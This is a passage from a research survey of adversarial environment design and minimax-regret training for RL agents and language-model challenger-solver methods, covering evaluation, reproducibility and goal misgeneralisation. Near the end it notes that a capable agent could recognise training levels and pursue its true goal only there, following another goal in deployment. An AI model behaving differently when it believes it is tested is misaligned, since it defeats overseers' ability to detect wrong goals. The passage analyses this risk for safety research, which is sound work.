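| Rewritten prompts, chosen for low estimated regret | 52.3% |

Choosing which prompts to rewrite by estimated regret raised the win rate by 8.5 points, compared with 5.9 when they were chosen uniformly. The 2.6-point difference is only slightly more than the standard error of a win rate on 500 prompts. The poor result for low-regret prompts is better evidence that the choice of prompts matters. With three other training algorithms, eva also did better than new human prompts, by 1.2 to 6.1 points.

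These gains are in average performance, and the experiments don't measure worst-case regret. The minimax regret guarantee would hold only if training reached an equilibrium and every answer were scored correctly. Ye and colleagues keep the reward model fixed and acknowledge that rewritten prompts may be unlike anything it was trained on.

### Rewards for intermediate difficulty

Many challenger-solver methods look adversarial but don't have a minimax objective. R-Zero, a 2025 method on which several later ones build, pays the challenger

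1 − 2 |p − ½|

where, as *Learning What to Practice* (2026) explains, p is the share of the solver's answers that agree with its most common answer. The payoff is highest when p is one half. A separate penalty discourages the challenger from repeating similar questions.

The payoffs differ most on questions that the solver rarely or never gets right. In the table, the solver answers each question eight times, and each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 otherwise.

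| The solver's eight answers | Minimax return (minus the average) | Estimated regret (best minus average) | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None correct, all different | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| None correct, all the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One correct, the rest all different | −0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| Four correct, the rest all different | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All correct | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A challenger that minimises return does best by asking questions the solver never answers correctly, including impossible ones. Estimated regret is highest when the solver succeeds in only one of its attempts, and R-Zero's payoff is highest when half the solver's answers agree. R-Zero therefore gives the challenger little reason to ask impossible questions, but the challenger's payoff can be high while the solver fails completely on other questions. An equilibrium would not bound the solver's worst case, for the same reason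 as with learnability.

R-Zero's payoff also measures agreement among the solver's answers rather than their correctness. If all eight answers contain the same mistake, the question looks mastered. As *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes, the solver's majority answer serves as the training label, so the solver learns the mistake when the majority is wrong on a question that R-Zero keeps. The paper adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver settle on different answers, since these disagreements can reveal errors that a single version makes consistently. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects on different grounds that a question the solver is uncertain about won't necessarily teach it to use tools, which is the skill that paper aims to improve.

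R-Zero's general approach produces harder questions. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the challenger trains for 5 steps and the solver for the next 10. The solver's accuracy drops sharply each time it receives a new set of questions.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) avoids majority voting by limiting the tasks to code. A single model proposes and solves coding problems, and running the code verifies the answers. The proposer is trained to produce learnable problems, so this isn't a minimax game either. The model reached strong results in mathematics and coding without outside training data. Execution gives much more reliable labels than a vote, but only for tasks whose answers a program can check.

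*J-Zero* (2026) combines an adversarial reward with a filter for intermediate difficulty. A third model, the judge, scores the solver's answers to the challenger's tasks. The challenger gets a higher reward when the average score is low, provided that its tasks are valid and varied, so the game is adversarial but not strictly zero-sum. The solver trains only on tasks where its answers' scores vary widely. This filter excludes impossible tasks on which every answer scores equally badly, though the challenger may still be rewarded for them.

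## How the games and the trained agents are evaluated

Most of the results above are averages, such as a win rate over 500 prompts or a solve rate over a dozen mazes. These averages measure how well an agent does on new levels. But minimax training is meant to protect the agent on its worst levels, and the theorems behind it assume that the agent and the adversary are at an equilibrium. Average performance, worst-case performance and closeness to equilibrium therefore need separate tests. For example, Beukman and colleagues used T-mazes to show that an agent at equilibrium may do poorly on ordinary levels.

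### Hand-made test levels

Researchers usually test the trained agent on levels that people designed, without further training. They call the result zero-shot performance. These levels resemble tasks that people care about, and reusing them lets researchers compare results across papers.

*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed results for 12 hand-made mazes. The PACE method scores a level by how much a trial update on it changes the agent's weights. The researchers trained 10 agents with each method and tested each agent for 100 episodes per maze. The table gives average solve rates, with the standard deviation between agents in brackets.

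| Test maze | Domain randomisation | PLR | Robust PLR | ACCEL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen rooms | 0.79 (0.21) | 0.54 (0.39) | 0.52 (0.43) | 0.93 (0.20) | 0.82 (0.31) |
| Sixteen rooms, fewer doors | 0.45 (0.37) | 0.89 (0.31) | 0.97 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.39) | 0.73 (0.44) |
| Labyrinth | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.75 (0.39) | 0.72 (0.42) | 0.61 (0.42) | 0.94 (0.15) |
| Average of all 12 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

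In the labyrinth, the standard deviations for the four older methods are close to the largest possible given their averages, so most of their agents must have solved it either nearly always or hardly ever. With 10 agents, the standard error of each average is about 0.13, so the labyrinth results are too imprecise to rank these four methods. Running more episodes wouldn't help much, because the variation comes from training. The ranking of methods also depends on the choice of mazes. ACCEL is far ahead of robust PLR in the sixteen rooms, but far behind when the rooms have fewer doors.

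Yuan and colleagues also used the 12 test mazes to choose their settings from a grid of 210 combinations. Although the agents never trained on these mazes, this selection favours settings that happen to suit those 12 mazes.

A summary score can hide failures. Yuan and colleagues' headline figure for PACE is an interquartile mean of 0.96, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. The plain average is lower, at 0.83, because the agents often fail in a few mazes. They also report an "optimality gap" of 0.17, the average shortfall from a perfect score. As no solve rate can exceed 1, the gap is 1 minus the average.

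Some failures may come from the time limit. In one type of randomly generated maze, every method solved 30% to 37% of episodes within 250 steps. The same PACE agents solved 72% of episodes in a much larger version when they had 3,000 steps.

In two-player games, an agent's score also depends on its opponent. Samvelyan therefore used cross-play, in which agents trained by different methods play each other on unseen levels.

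### The worst few per cent

Rutherford and colleagues object that hand-made levels are arbitrary and don't test whether an agent is robust to its worst solvable levels. Their alternative is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of success:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels that are solvable.
2. Run the agent for 10 episodes on each.
3. Pick the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again on those levels only, and report its average success rate in the new episodes.

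They repeat this for every trained agent, so each is evaluated on the levels where it performs worst. At α = 100, the result is the ordinary average.

An invented example with 10 levels and α = 20 shows how CVaR can reverse a ranking:

| Agent | Successes on each of levels 1–8 | Level 9 | Level 10 | Average | Second run, levels 9 and 10 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.84 | 4 and 2 of 10 | 0.3 |
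| B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.78 | 8 and 8 of 10 | 0.8 |

Agent A has the better average, but agent B is much more reliable on its worst levels.

The second run removes selection bias. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every level, then among 10,000 levels, some will have only five or six successes in 10 episodes by chance. The worst 1% would show a success rate of about 58% in the first run, but about 90% in the second.

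Unsolvable levels have to be removed before the CVaR is computed, because every agent fails them. If they made up 5% of the sample, the CVaR at α = 5 would be 0 for every agent, and at α = 10 no agent could score above 0.5. A walled-off maze causes the same problem for an adversary that minimises return.

Checking solvability is harder outside simple mazes. In JaxNav with four robots, Rutherford and colleagues check each robot's route separately, which doesn't show that two robots can pass each other in a narrow corridor. In Kinetix, the physics environment, there is usually no practical way to tell whether a level is solvable.

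Rutherford and colleagues also compare methods in pairs, by counting how many levels one method solves x% of the time and the other y%. This shows whether one method is better on nearly all levels or each does worse on some, which can't be determined from their average solve rates.

CVaR is still an average over randomly drawn levels, so it can miss rare traps, just as a level buffer can. Like learnability, it does not measure how quickly the agent reaches the goal.

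### Distance from equilibrium

The standard measure of how far two players are from a Nash equilibrium is exploitability, the total that they could gain if each switched to its best reply while the other stayed fixed. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes it as common in two-player zero-sum games. With regret as the payoff, it is

max over θ of Regret_θ(π) − min over π′ of E[ Regret_θ(π′) ], with θ drawn from Λ

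The first term is the agent's regret against the best possible adversary. The second is the irreducible regret of the current adversary's levels. In the hidden-goal game, suppose the adversary hides the goal on each side half the time and the agent goes left 60% of the time. A new adversary that always hides the goal on the right raises the regret from 0.5 to 0.6, while a new agent can't get below 0.5, so the exploitability is 0.1. At equilibrium it would be 0, although the agent's regret would still be 0.5.

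In small games, a computer can find the best replies exactly. *NashPG* (2025) does this for two simple forms of poker. For larger games, it freezes the policy and trains a new opponent against it for 10,000 updates. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) tests its agents for a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy by training two kinds of opponent against a frozen agent. One uses standard reinforcement learning and treats the agent as a black box, while the other starts from the agent's networks.

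*Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) applies the same measure to neural networks that generate images, and notes that the measure assumes perfect best replies. A weak opponent makes a policy look less exploitable than it is. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the search for a strong opponent failed, but a high estimate, if measured accurately, shows a real weakness.

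The main comparisons of PAIRED, PLR, ACCEL, SFL and NCC don't report exploitability. The closest tests in related work measure only the adversary's side. One of these, Pinto and colleagues' test with new adversaries, used return as the payoff instead of regret.

Samvelyan's method MADRID looks for situations where a trained football agent has high regret. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and stores a level for each cell and each of several reference policies. It then alters a stored level and keeps the new version if the reference policy outscores the agent by more than before. The stored levels map the agent's weaknesses, but because MADRID measures regret relative to the reference policies, it can't find mistakes the agent shares with them.

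Minigrid would be a good place to test an agent's largest regret properly, because regret can be computed exactly there. A researcher could freeze the agent, train several new generators against it, and report the highest regret any of them finds. That value would be a lower bound on the agent's largest regret, and the search could reveal failures that a sample of 10,000 random mazes would miss.

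### What the test beds can show

Seven environments account for most of the experiments.

| Environment | What differs between levels | Usual test | Exact regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | Walls, start and goal | 8 or 12 hand-made mazes | Yes |
| Car racing | Shape of the track | 20 Formula 1 tracks | No |
| BipedalWalker (the two-legged walker) | Terrain | Six obstacle courses | No |
| JaxNav | Obstacles, starts and goals | Hand-made and random maps | Only approximate |
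| XLand-Minigrid | Rules and goals | Held-out sets of rules | No |
| Craftax | Layout of the game world | Random worlds | No |
| Kinetix | Shapes, joints, motors and thrusters | 74 hand-made levels | No |

Regret can be computed exactly in Minigrid, so researchers can tell whether a method fails because regret is the wrong target or because the method estimates regret poorly. Because Minigrid mazes usually become harder gradually, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* added keys and doors. Car racing and BipedalWalker test continuous control with rewards throughout the episode, where a simple success rate is less informative.

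JaxNav is the closest of the seven to a practical robotics task. The gaps between its obstacles are about as tight as those in the BARN Challenge, an annual robot navigation contest. Rutherford and colleagues have not tested the policies on physical robots, but they expect transfer to be possible because another team achieved it with a simulator of similar fidelity.

XLand-Minigrid tests whether an agent can work out new rules over repeated attempts. Its levels come from a fixed database, so ACCEL can't edit them. Craftax uses random worlds for both training and testing, so it can show whether a curriculum speeds up learning, but not how an agent copes with unfamiliar kinds of level.

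In *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), the agent must make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. This rule covers tasks from walking to pinball. The level generator discards levels that are solved when the agent does nothing, but it can't screen out impossible ones. Kinetix therefore tests how well a curriculum works when many of the available levels are useless.

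Some of these tests no longer separate the best methods. Monette and colleagues call the results in single-robot JaxNav "highly saturated". The eight-maze test in ordinary Minigrid is nearly saturated too, with DEGen averaging 0.96 in 2026. Harder versions, such as the largest mazes with keys, still leave room for improvement.

Monette and colleagues found XLand-Minigrid less saturated. Craftax is far from saturated, and *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) cites a result of 20.6% of its maximum reward after 4 billion steps. In Kinetix, agents trained by Matthews and colleagues solved most of the small hand-made levels but progressed slowly and unevenly on the large ones over 5 billion steps.

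### Re-implementing the methods

Much of the early evidence comes from a single codebase, dcd, which includes PAIRED, PLR, robust PLR, REPAIRED and ACCEL, according to *Syllabus* (2024). Two groups later rewrote the main methods to run entirely on GPUs. *minimax* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) cut a PAIRED run from 426 hours to 7. *JaxUED* (Coward, Beukman and Foerster, 2024) puts each method in a nearly self-contained file that researchers can easily modify.

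The table compares average solve rates on test mazes, over 10 agents per method.

| Codebase | Domain randomisation | PAIRED | Robust PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dcd | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| minimax | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| JaxUED, up to 60 walls | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| JaxUED, up to 25 walls | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.46 | – |

In JaxUED, domain randomisation did about as well as the best adversarial methods with up to 60 walls, and Coward and colleagues report that it did significantly better than all of them with 25 walls. In minimax, domain randomisation did far worse than robust PLR and ACCEL. Coward and colleagues quote lower figures for minimax, 0.70 for robust PLR and 0.73 for ACCEL, which would reduce the disagreement.

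One possible reason for the difference is how the programs handle unfinished episodes. PLR runs the agent on a batch of levels for a fixed number of steps and then moves to a new batch, cutting off any episode still in progress. Coward and colleagues say that earlier code did the same for domain randomisation. Their code lets each episode finish before drawing a new level, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. They did not test this change separately, so its contribution is unknown.

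Monette and colleagues conclude that domain randomisation can compete in simple environments but falls behind in complex ones. The evidence that it falls behind depends on the method it is compared with. In Kinetix, Matthews and colleagues found that PLR and ACCEL were no better than domain randomisation, and used SFL for their main experiments. The result was similar in four-robot JaxNav, where only SFL outperformed domain randomisation. When Rutherford and colleagues tested single-robot JaxNav with half the usual density of obstacles, SFL still performed best, probably because steering remains difficult even in open space.

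Studies disagree about which methods work best in Craftax. Monette and colleagues report that PLR with MaxMC was the strongest environment design method in *Craftax* (2024), the paper that introduced the game. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, domain randomisation had an average reward of 27.7, compared with 25.4 for PLR, 23.8 for robust PLR and 22.7 for ACCEL. PACE reached 31.2, although its settings were again chosen on the test levels. Yuan and colleagues did not use MaxMC with PLR, robust PLR or ACCEL, so the choice of score may explain the disagreement. Complexity alone does not make PLR or ACCEL worth using, and a new method should have to beat well-implemented domain randomisation.

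### Counting the cost

Adversarial methods spend part of their experience on scoring levels or training an antagonist. Coward and colleagues therefore count every step that any agent takes in a maze:

- For domain randomisation, total steps = episode steps per batch × parallel mazes × updates.
- For replay methods, the last factor is the number of batches of new, replayed and edited levels combined.
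- For PAIRED, the total is doubled because there are two agents.

A batch runs 256 steps in each of 32 parallel mazes, for a total of 8,192 steps. The following table applies these formulas, assuming that replay methods replay levels half the time and that ACCEL edits levels after every replay.

| Method | Agent's updates in 246 million steps | Steps for 30,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, PLR | 30,000 | 246 million |
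| Robust PLR | 15,000 | 492 million |
| PAIRED | 15,000 | 492 million |
| ACCEL, learning only from replays | 10,000 | 737 million |

Earlier papers counted only the protagonist's steps and left out the antagonist's. PAIRED's total still leaves out the steps its adversary takes to build the mazes.

Many papers instead give every method the same number of updates. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) does this for ACCEL, on the grounds that the total number of steps is often similar for ACCEL and robust PLR. This may be a fair comparison between those two, but it leaves out the extra experience both need compared with domain randomisation.

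The reported numbers of updates and steps are sometimes inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues list 30,000 updates and 245 million steps for every method in Minigrid, including robust PLR and ACCEL, which they say did not learn from new levels. By Coward and colleagues' formulas, these two methods either had fewer updates or used more steps. Neither count includes the trial update that PACE computes to score each new level and then discards.

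The right unit for comparing methods depends on which resource is scarce. On a physical robot or a slow simulator, steps are scarce, so a fair comparison fixes the total number of steps. On a graphics processor, updates can take longer than steps. With equal steps in JaxUED, robust PLR took 1.0 hour and domain randomisation took 1.5, because robust PLR made fewer updates. Similarly, in Rutherford and colleagues' Minigrid runs, scoring levels for SFL took 2.2 of the 37.9 seconds in each round of training and testing.

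## Minimax regret and learning the wrong goal

Most of the tests above measure whether an agent can find its way through an unfamiliar maze. An agent can do this well and still go to the wrong place. Suppose a simulated mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. It may learn to go to the cheese or to the corner, because both habits earn almost the same reward. If the cheese is then moved to the middle of the maze, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner will still navigate skilfully to the corner instead of going to the cheese.

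Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in unfamiliar situations but pursues the wrong goal. They contrast it with the more familiar failure in which an agent does nothing sensible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that making agents more capable in new situations without correcting their goals could make outcomes worse, because the agents would use the extra ability to pursue the wrong goal.

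The proposed remedy is minimax regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so an adversary rewarded for regret gains by moving the cheese out of the corner.

### Two goals that agree in training

The formal account has a true goal and a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner". Training rewards only the true goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so training on that level never penalises the best policies for reaching the corner.

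A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible. Most mazes with the cheese outside the corner are distinguishing, since a mouse can achieve the proxy goal by running to the corner and staying there, without getting the cheese. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and a larger β in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this change a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. It is most worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

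Their Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and a policy is near-optimal if its average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, then some near-optimal policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and its true return there is more than βC below the best possible.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal on every level. This policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others. Since the others make up only a fraction α of training, its average loss is at most α.

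With α = 1% and ε = 2%, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in training, so it counts as near-optimal. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of deployment mazes, and the mouse gets 0 in those mazes when 0.98 was possible, its average loss is 0.88. The theorem shows only that the objective permits such a policy. Whether training produces it depends on what neural networks learn most easily.

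### What minimax regret rules out

By Theorem 2, if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best possible on every distribution of levels in Θ, including the one in deployment.

The proof is short. Average regret can't exceed the largest regret, so for any distribution Λ

E[ Regret_θ(π) ] ≤ max over θ of Regret_θ(π) ≤ v + ε, with θ drawn from Λ on the left

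where v is the smallest achievable value of the largest regret. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole level. A single policy can then be optimal on every level, so v is 0. For the same reason, the average regret is exactly the amount by which the agent falls short of the best average return.

With ε = 2%, this excludes the mouse that always goes to the corner, because its regret is 0.98 in some mazes, however rare they are in training. The proof doesn't use the proxy goal, so the designer doesn't have to guess which wrong goal the agent might learn. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of optimal on every distribution must be within ε of minimax regret.

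Once v is 0, though, the theorem establishes little more than that a policy close to optimal on every level is close to optimal on every mixture of levels. The difficulty is in finding such a policy. The two theorems also use ε very differently, since it limits an average in Theorem 1 but the shortfall on every maze in Theorem 2. Ordinary training would do much better if it got closer to the optimum. With α = 1%, an average loss below 0.001 would let the mouse ignore the cheese in only about a tenth of the distinguishing mazes.

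An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee. At an approximate equilibrium, the agent could gain at most ε by changing its policy and the adversary at most δ by changing its levels, and the bound becomes ε + δ. If the adversary never finds a maze with the cheese away from the corner, δ may be close to 1, which leaves no guarantee.

Partial observability weakens it too, by adding the gap g described earlier. Suppose Θ also contains the hidden-goal levels, where every policy has a maximum regret of at least 0.5. A mouse that runs to the corner half the time in ordinary mazes has a regret of at most 0.5 in those mazes, so minimax regret permits this behavior even when ε is 0.

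Being within ε of optimal may also be a poor measure of safety. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that distance from the optimum can't distinguish a slightly disappointing outcome from a disaster. They propose two other reference points, the value if nobody deploys the agent and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. They call an outcome more catastrophic the further its value falls from the first towards the second.

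Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1, deploying no agent is worth 0.99, and events unrelated to human wishes are worth 0.975. An agent that achieves 0.98 is within 2% of optimal, yet compared with deploying no agent, it loses two thirds of the value that people would lose if events were unrelated to their wishes. Values could be this close together if 0 represents the worst that a malicious agent could do. The objection matters little in a maze, where the worst outcome is missing the cheese.

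### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three fully observable worlds, each 13 by 13 tiles. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that agents trained with domain randomisation needed to avoid learning the wrong goal.

| World | Most training levels | Test levels | Wrong goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | 10% |
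| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends when the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that goes to the dish first doesn't get the cheese. In Keys and Chests, only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up one key. Collecting every key is useful when keys are scarce but wastes time when there are 10 keys for three chests.

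The share α ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. Domain randomisation sampled levels from this mixture, robust PLR replayed those with the highest regret, and ACCEL also edited them. Both adversarial methods ran with each of two measures of regret. One compared the agent's latest average return with the exact best return, and computing that best return in Keys and Chests required checking 21,600 possible orders of collection. The other replaced the exact best return with the highest return any agent had achieved on that level during training.

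Below the thresholds in the table, agents trained with domain randomisation still did well on ordinary training levels. On the test levels they reached the corner or the dish instead of the cheese, so they had kept their skill and learned the wrong goal. The evidence is less direct in Keys and Chests, where the proxy goal is harder to define and the researchers measured how many keys the mouse was carrying.

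The adversarial methods did better in most cases. In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and regret measure avoided the wrong goal at α = 1%. ACCEL with exact regret avoided it in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. At that lowest share, a run in either cheese world contained about 16 distinguishing levels, if each of the 256 parallel environments received a new level in every sampling round. Domain randomisation would train on about as many, but only once each, while ACCEL could replay them and make variants by changing the walls or the mouse's starting point.

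Theorem 2 relies on this mechanism. With one exception, the adversaries chose distinguishing levels more often than those levels occurred in the training distribution.

More experience doesn't seem to explain the difference. All methods updated the agent on the same number of steps, but judging by the published replay rates, the adversarial methods used about three times as many steps in total. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained domain randomisation in Cheese on a Dish for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. This gradually fixed the problem at α = 0.1%. At lower values of α, domain randomisation still did worse than most of the adversarial methods did after 200 million steps.

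The thresholds vary with the experimental setup. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input represented the dish six times and the cheese once, which made the dish easier to learn. With a single copy of each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small α. In CoinRun, a platform game that Langosco and colleagues modified, making 2% of the levels distinguishing was enough.

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese at 122 different spots in one maze, even some of the successful agents missed it at a few positions.

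The exception was Keys and Chests with estimated regret, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. An agent rarely gets a high return by luck on a level with few chests, so the best recorded return is far below what is possible and the level's estimated regret is low. ACCEL then filled its buffer with variants of the wrong levels. The poor estimates harmed Robust PLR less, since it can only choose among sampled levels.

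An adversary that minimises return did not work as a substitute for one that maximises regret. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was walled off in about 80% of the mazes in the adversary's buffer for most values of α, compared with 18% of random mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents performed badly even on the ordinary training levels.

### Why the corner comes first

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why a network would learn to go to the corner at all. They trained agents by domain randomisation in a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In one run, the cheese was at a random position in 60% of levels and in the corner in the other 40%.

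The agent first moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. It then headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change, while a measure of the policy's complexity rose. Over 25 runs, this measure averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

Their theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which weighs regret against complexity. It prefers a simple policy with more regret until the number of episodes n is large enough that

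n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in average regret)

The formula suggests how an adversary could help. Going to the corner has a regret of 0.98 in a maze with the cheese elsewhere. This adds about 0.01 to average regret if 1% of levels are such mazes, and 0.49 if an adversary raises their share to half. The right-hand side of the formula then becomes 50 times smaller, and the learner stops going to the corner much sooner. This is only a rough guide, because Elliott and colleagues did not study adversaries, and nobody has proved that ordinary neural network training follows the formula.

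### What the argument needs

Theorem 2 covers only levels in Θ, so Θ has to include levels where the true and proxy goals require different behavior. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not move the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let edits move it anywhere, ACCEL avoided the wrong goal even with α = 0. This worked only because someone had let the adversary change the cheese's position.

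It is hard to know in advance which features of an environment to make adjustable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, then made them choose between pairs of other objects. The agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Their choices were also consistent enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted, for about 90% of held-out pairs, which object the agent would pick more often.

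If every cross in Θ is red and every red object is a cross, an agent that seeks crosses and one that seeks red things both have zero regret, so no adversary limited to Θ can distinguish them. Brown and Young also found that agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first. If an adversary finds levels that distinguish the two goals only late in training, it may therefore have to undo a preference the agent has already learned, though Brown and Young did not test adversarial training.

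However, Θ may not need to cover every case. In a further experiment, the distinguishing levels in training placed the cheese only in a region near the corner, while the test levels placed it anywhere. Domain randomisation did badly for every region size, but the adversarial methods sometimes produced agents that went to the cheese wherever it was in the maze, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

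The adversary also has to find the levels that reveal a wrong goal. This gets harder in larger environments, as it did in the large key mazes. For realistic settings, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* suggests that the generator could be a world model, a network that produces what the agent would observe. This could greatly expand the set of situations available for training.

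Training on a larger set of situations depends more on the reward, which must be correct where the goals diverge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in such unusual situations. Suppose the program that computes the reward recognises cheese by its yellow colour, and so rewards the agent for lemons too. An agent that ignores lemons will appear to have high regret, so the adversary will supply levels full of lemons until the agent learns to chase them. When the reward is faulty, minimax regret can therefore teach the agent the wrong goal more thoroughly than random training would.

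One response is to treat the reward as uncertain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* suggests choosing the policy that minimizes worst-case regret over all plausible strengths of correlation between the training reward and the true one. This remains a proposal for future work. According to the paper, the main difficulty would probably be estimating how often the policy visits each situation.

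Finally, the method needs a usable estimate of regret, and most estimates fail when the agent has firmly learned the wrong goal. A mouse that, in a certain maze, always runs to the corner and never touches the cheese has a true regret of 0.98 there. But if no earlier attempt succeeded, the regret estimated from the best return so far is 0, and so are learnability and MNA. These scores can reveal the mistake only if the mouse sometimes finds the cheese by accident, or found it earlier in training, when it still wandered. Computing regret exactly avoids the problem but requires a solver.

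### Would more capable systems make better adversaries?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope the approach will work better as AI systems improve, because a more capable system should also be a more capable adversary, better at finding or constructing the rare situations that reveal a wrong goal. If they are right, the protection would improve as the consequences of a wrong goal became more serious.

Their experiments give this only limited support. With exact regret, the more flexible adversary protected agents at lower values of α. But ACCEL's flexibility comes from random edits, and neither ACCEL nor robust PLR trains its adversary, so the comparison doesn't show what a more capable learner would do as the adversary. In the earlier experiments with PAIRED, a trained adversary often did worse than random search.

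Keys and Chests is evidence against the hope, because the more flexible adversary made things worse there when it relied on a biased estimate. A more capable adversary could exploit such an estimate more effectively. Dharna and colleagues point out that PAIRED's adversary has an incentive to help the antagonist succeed. A more capable adversary would have more ways to do so.

The agent being trained would also be more capable. If it could tell training levels from real situations, it could pursue the true goal throughout Θ and another goal in deployment. Its regret in Θ would be zero, so improving the adversary's search would not reveal the other goal.

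A direct test would pair the same kind of agent with increasingly capable trained adversaries, using exact regret in one set of runs and estimated regret in another, and measure the smallest α at which the agent still learns the true goal. If this threshold fell as adversaries improved, but only with exact regret, better estimates would matter more than better adversaries. If it rose with estimated regret, as the results in Keys and Chests suggest it might, more capable adversaries would be making the problem worse.
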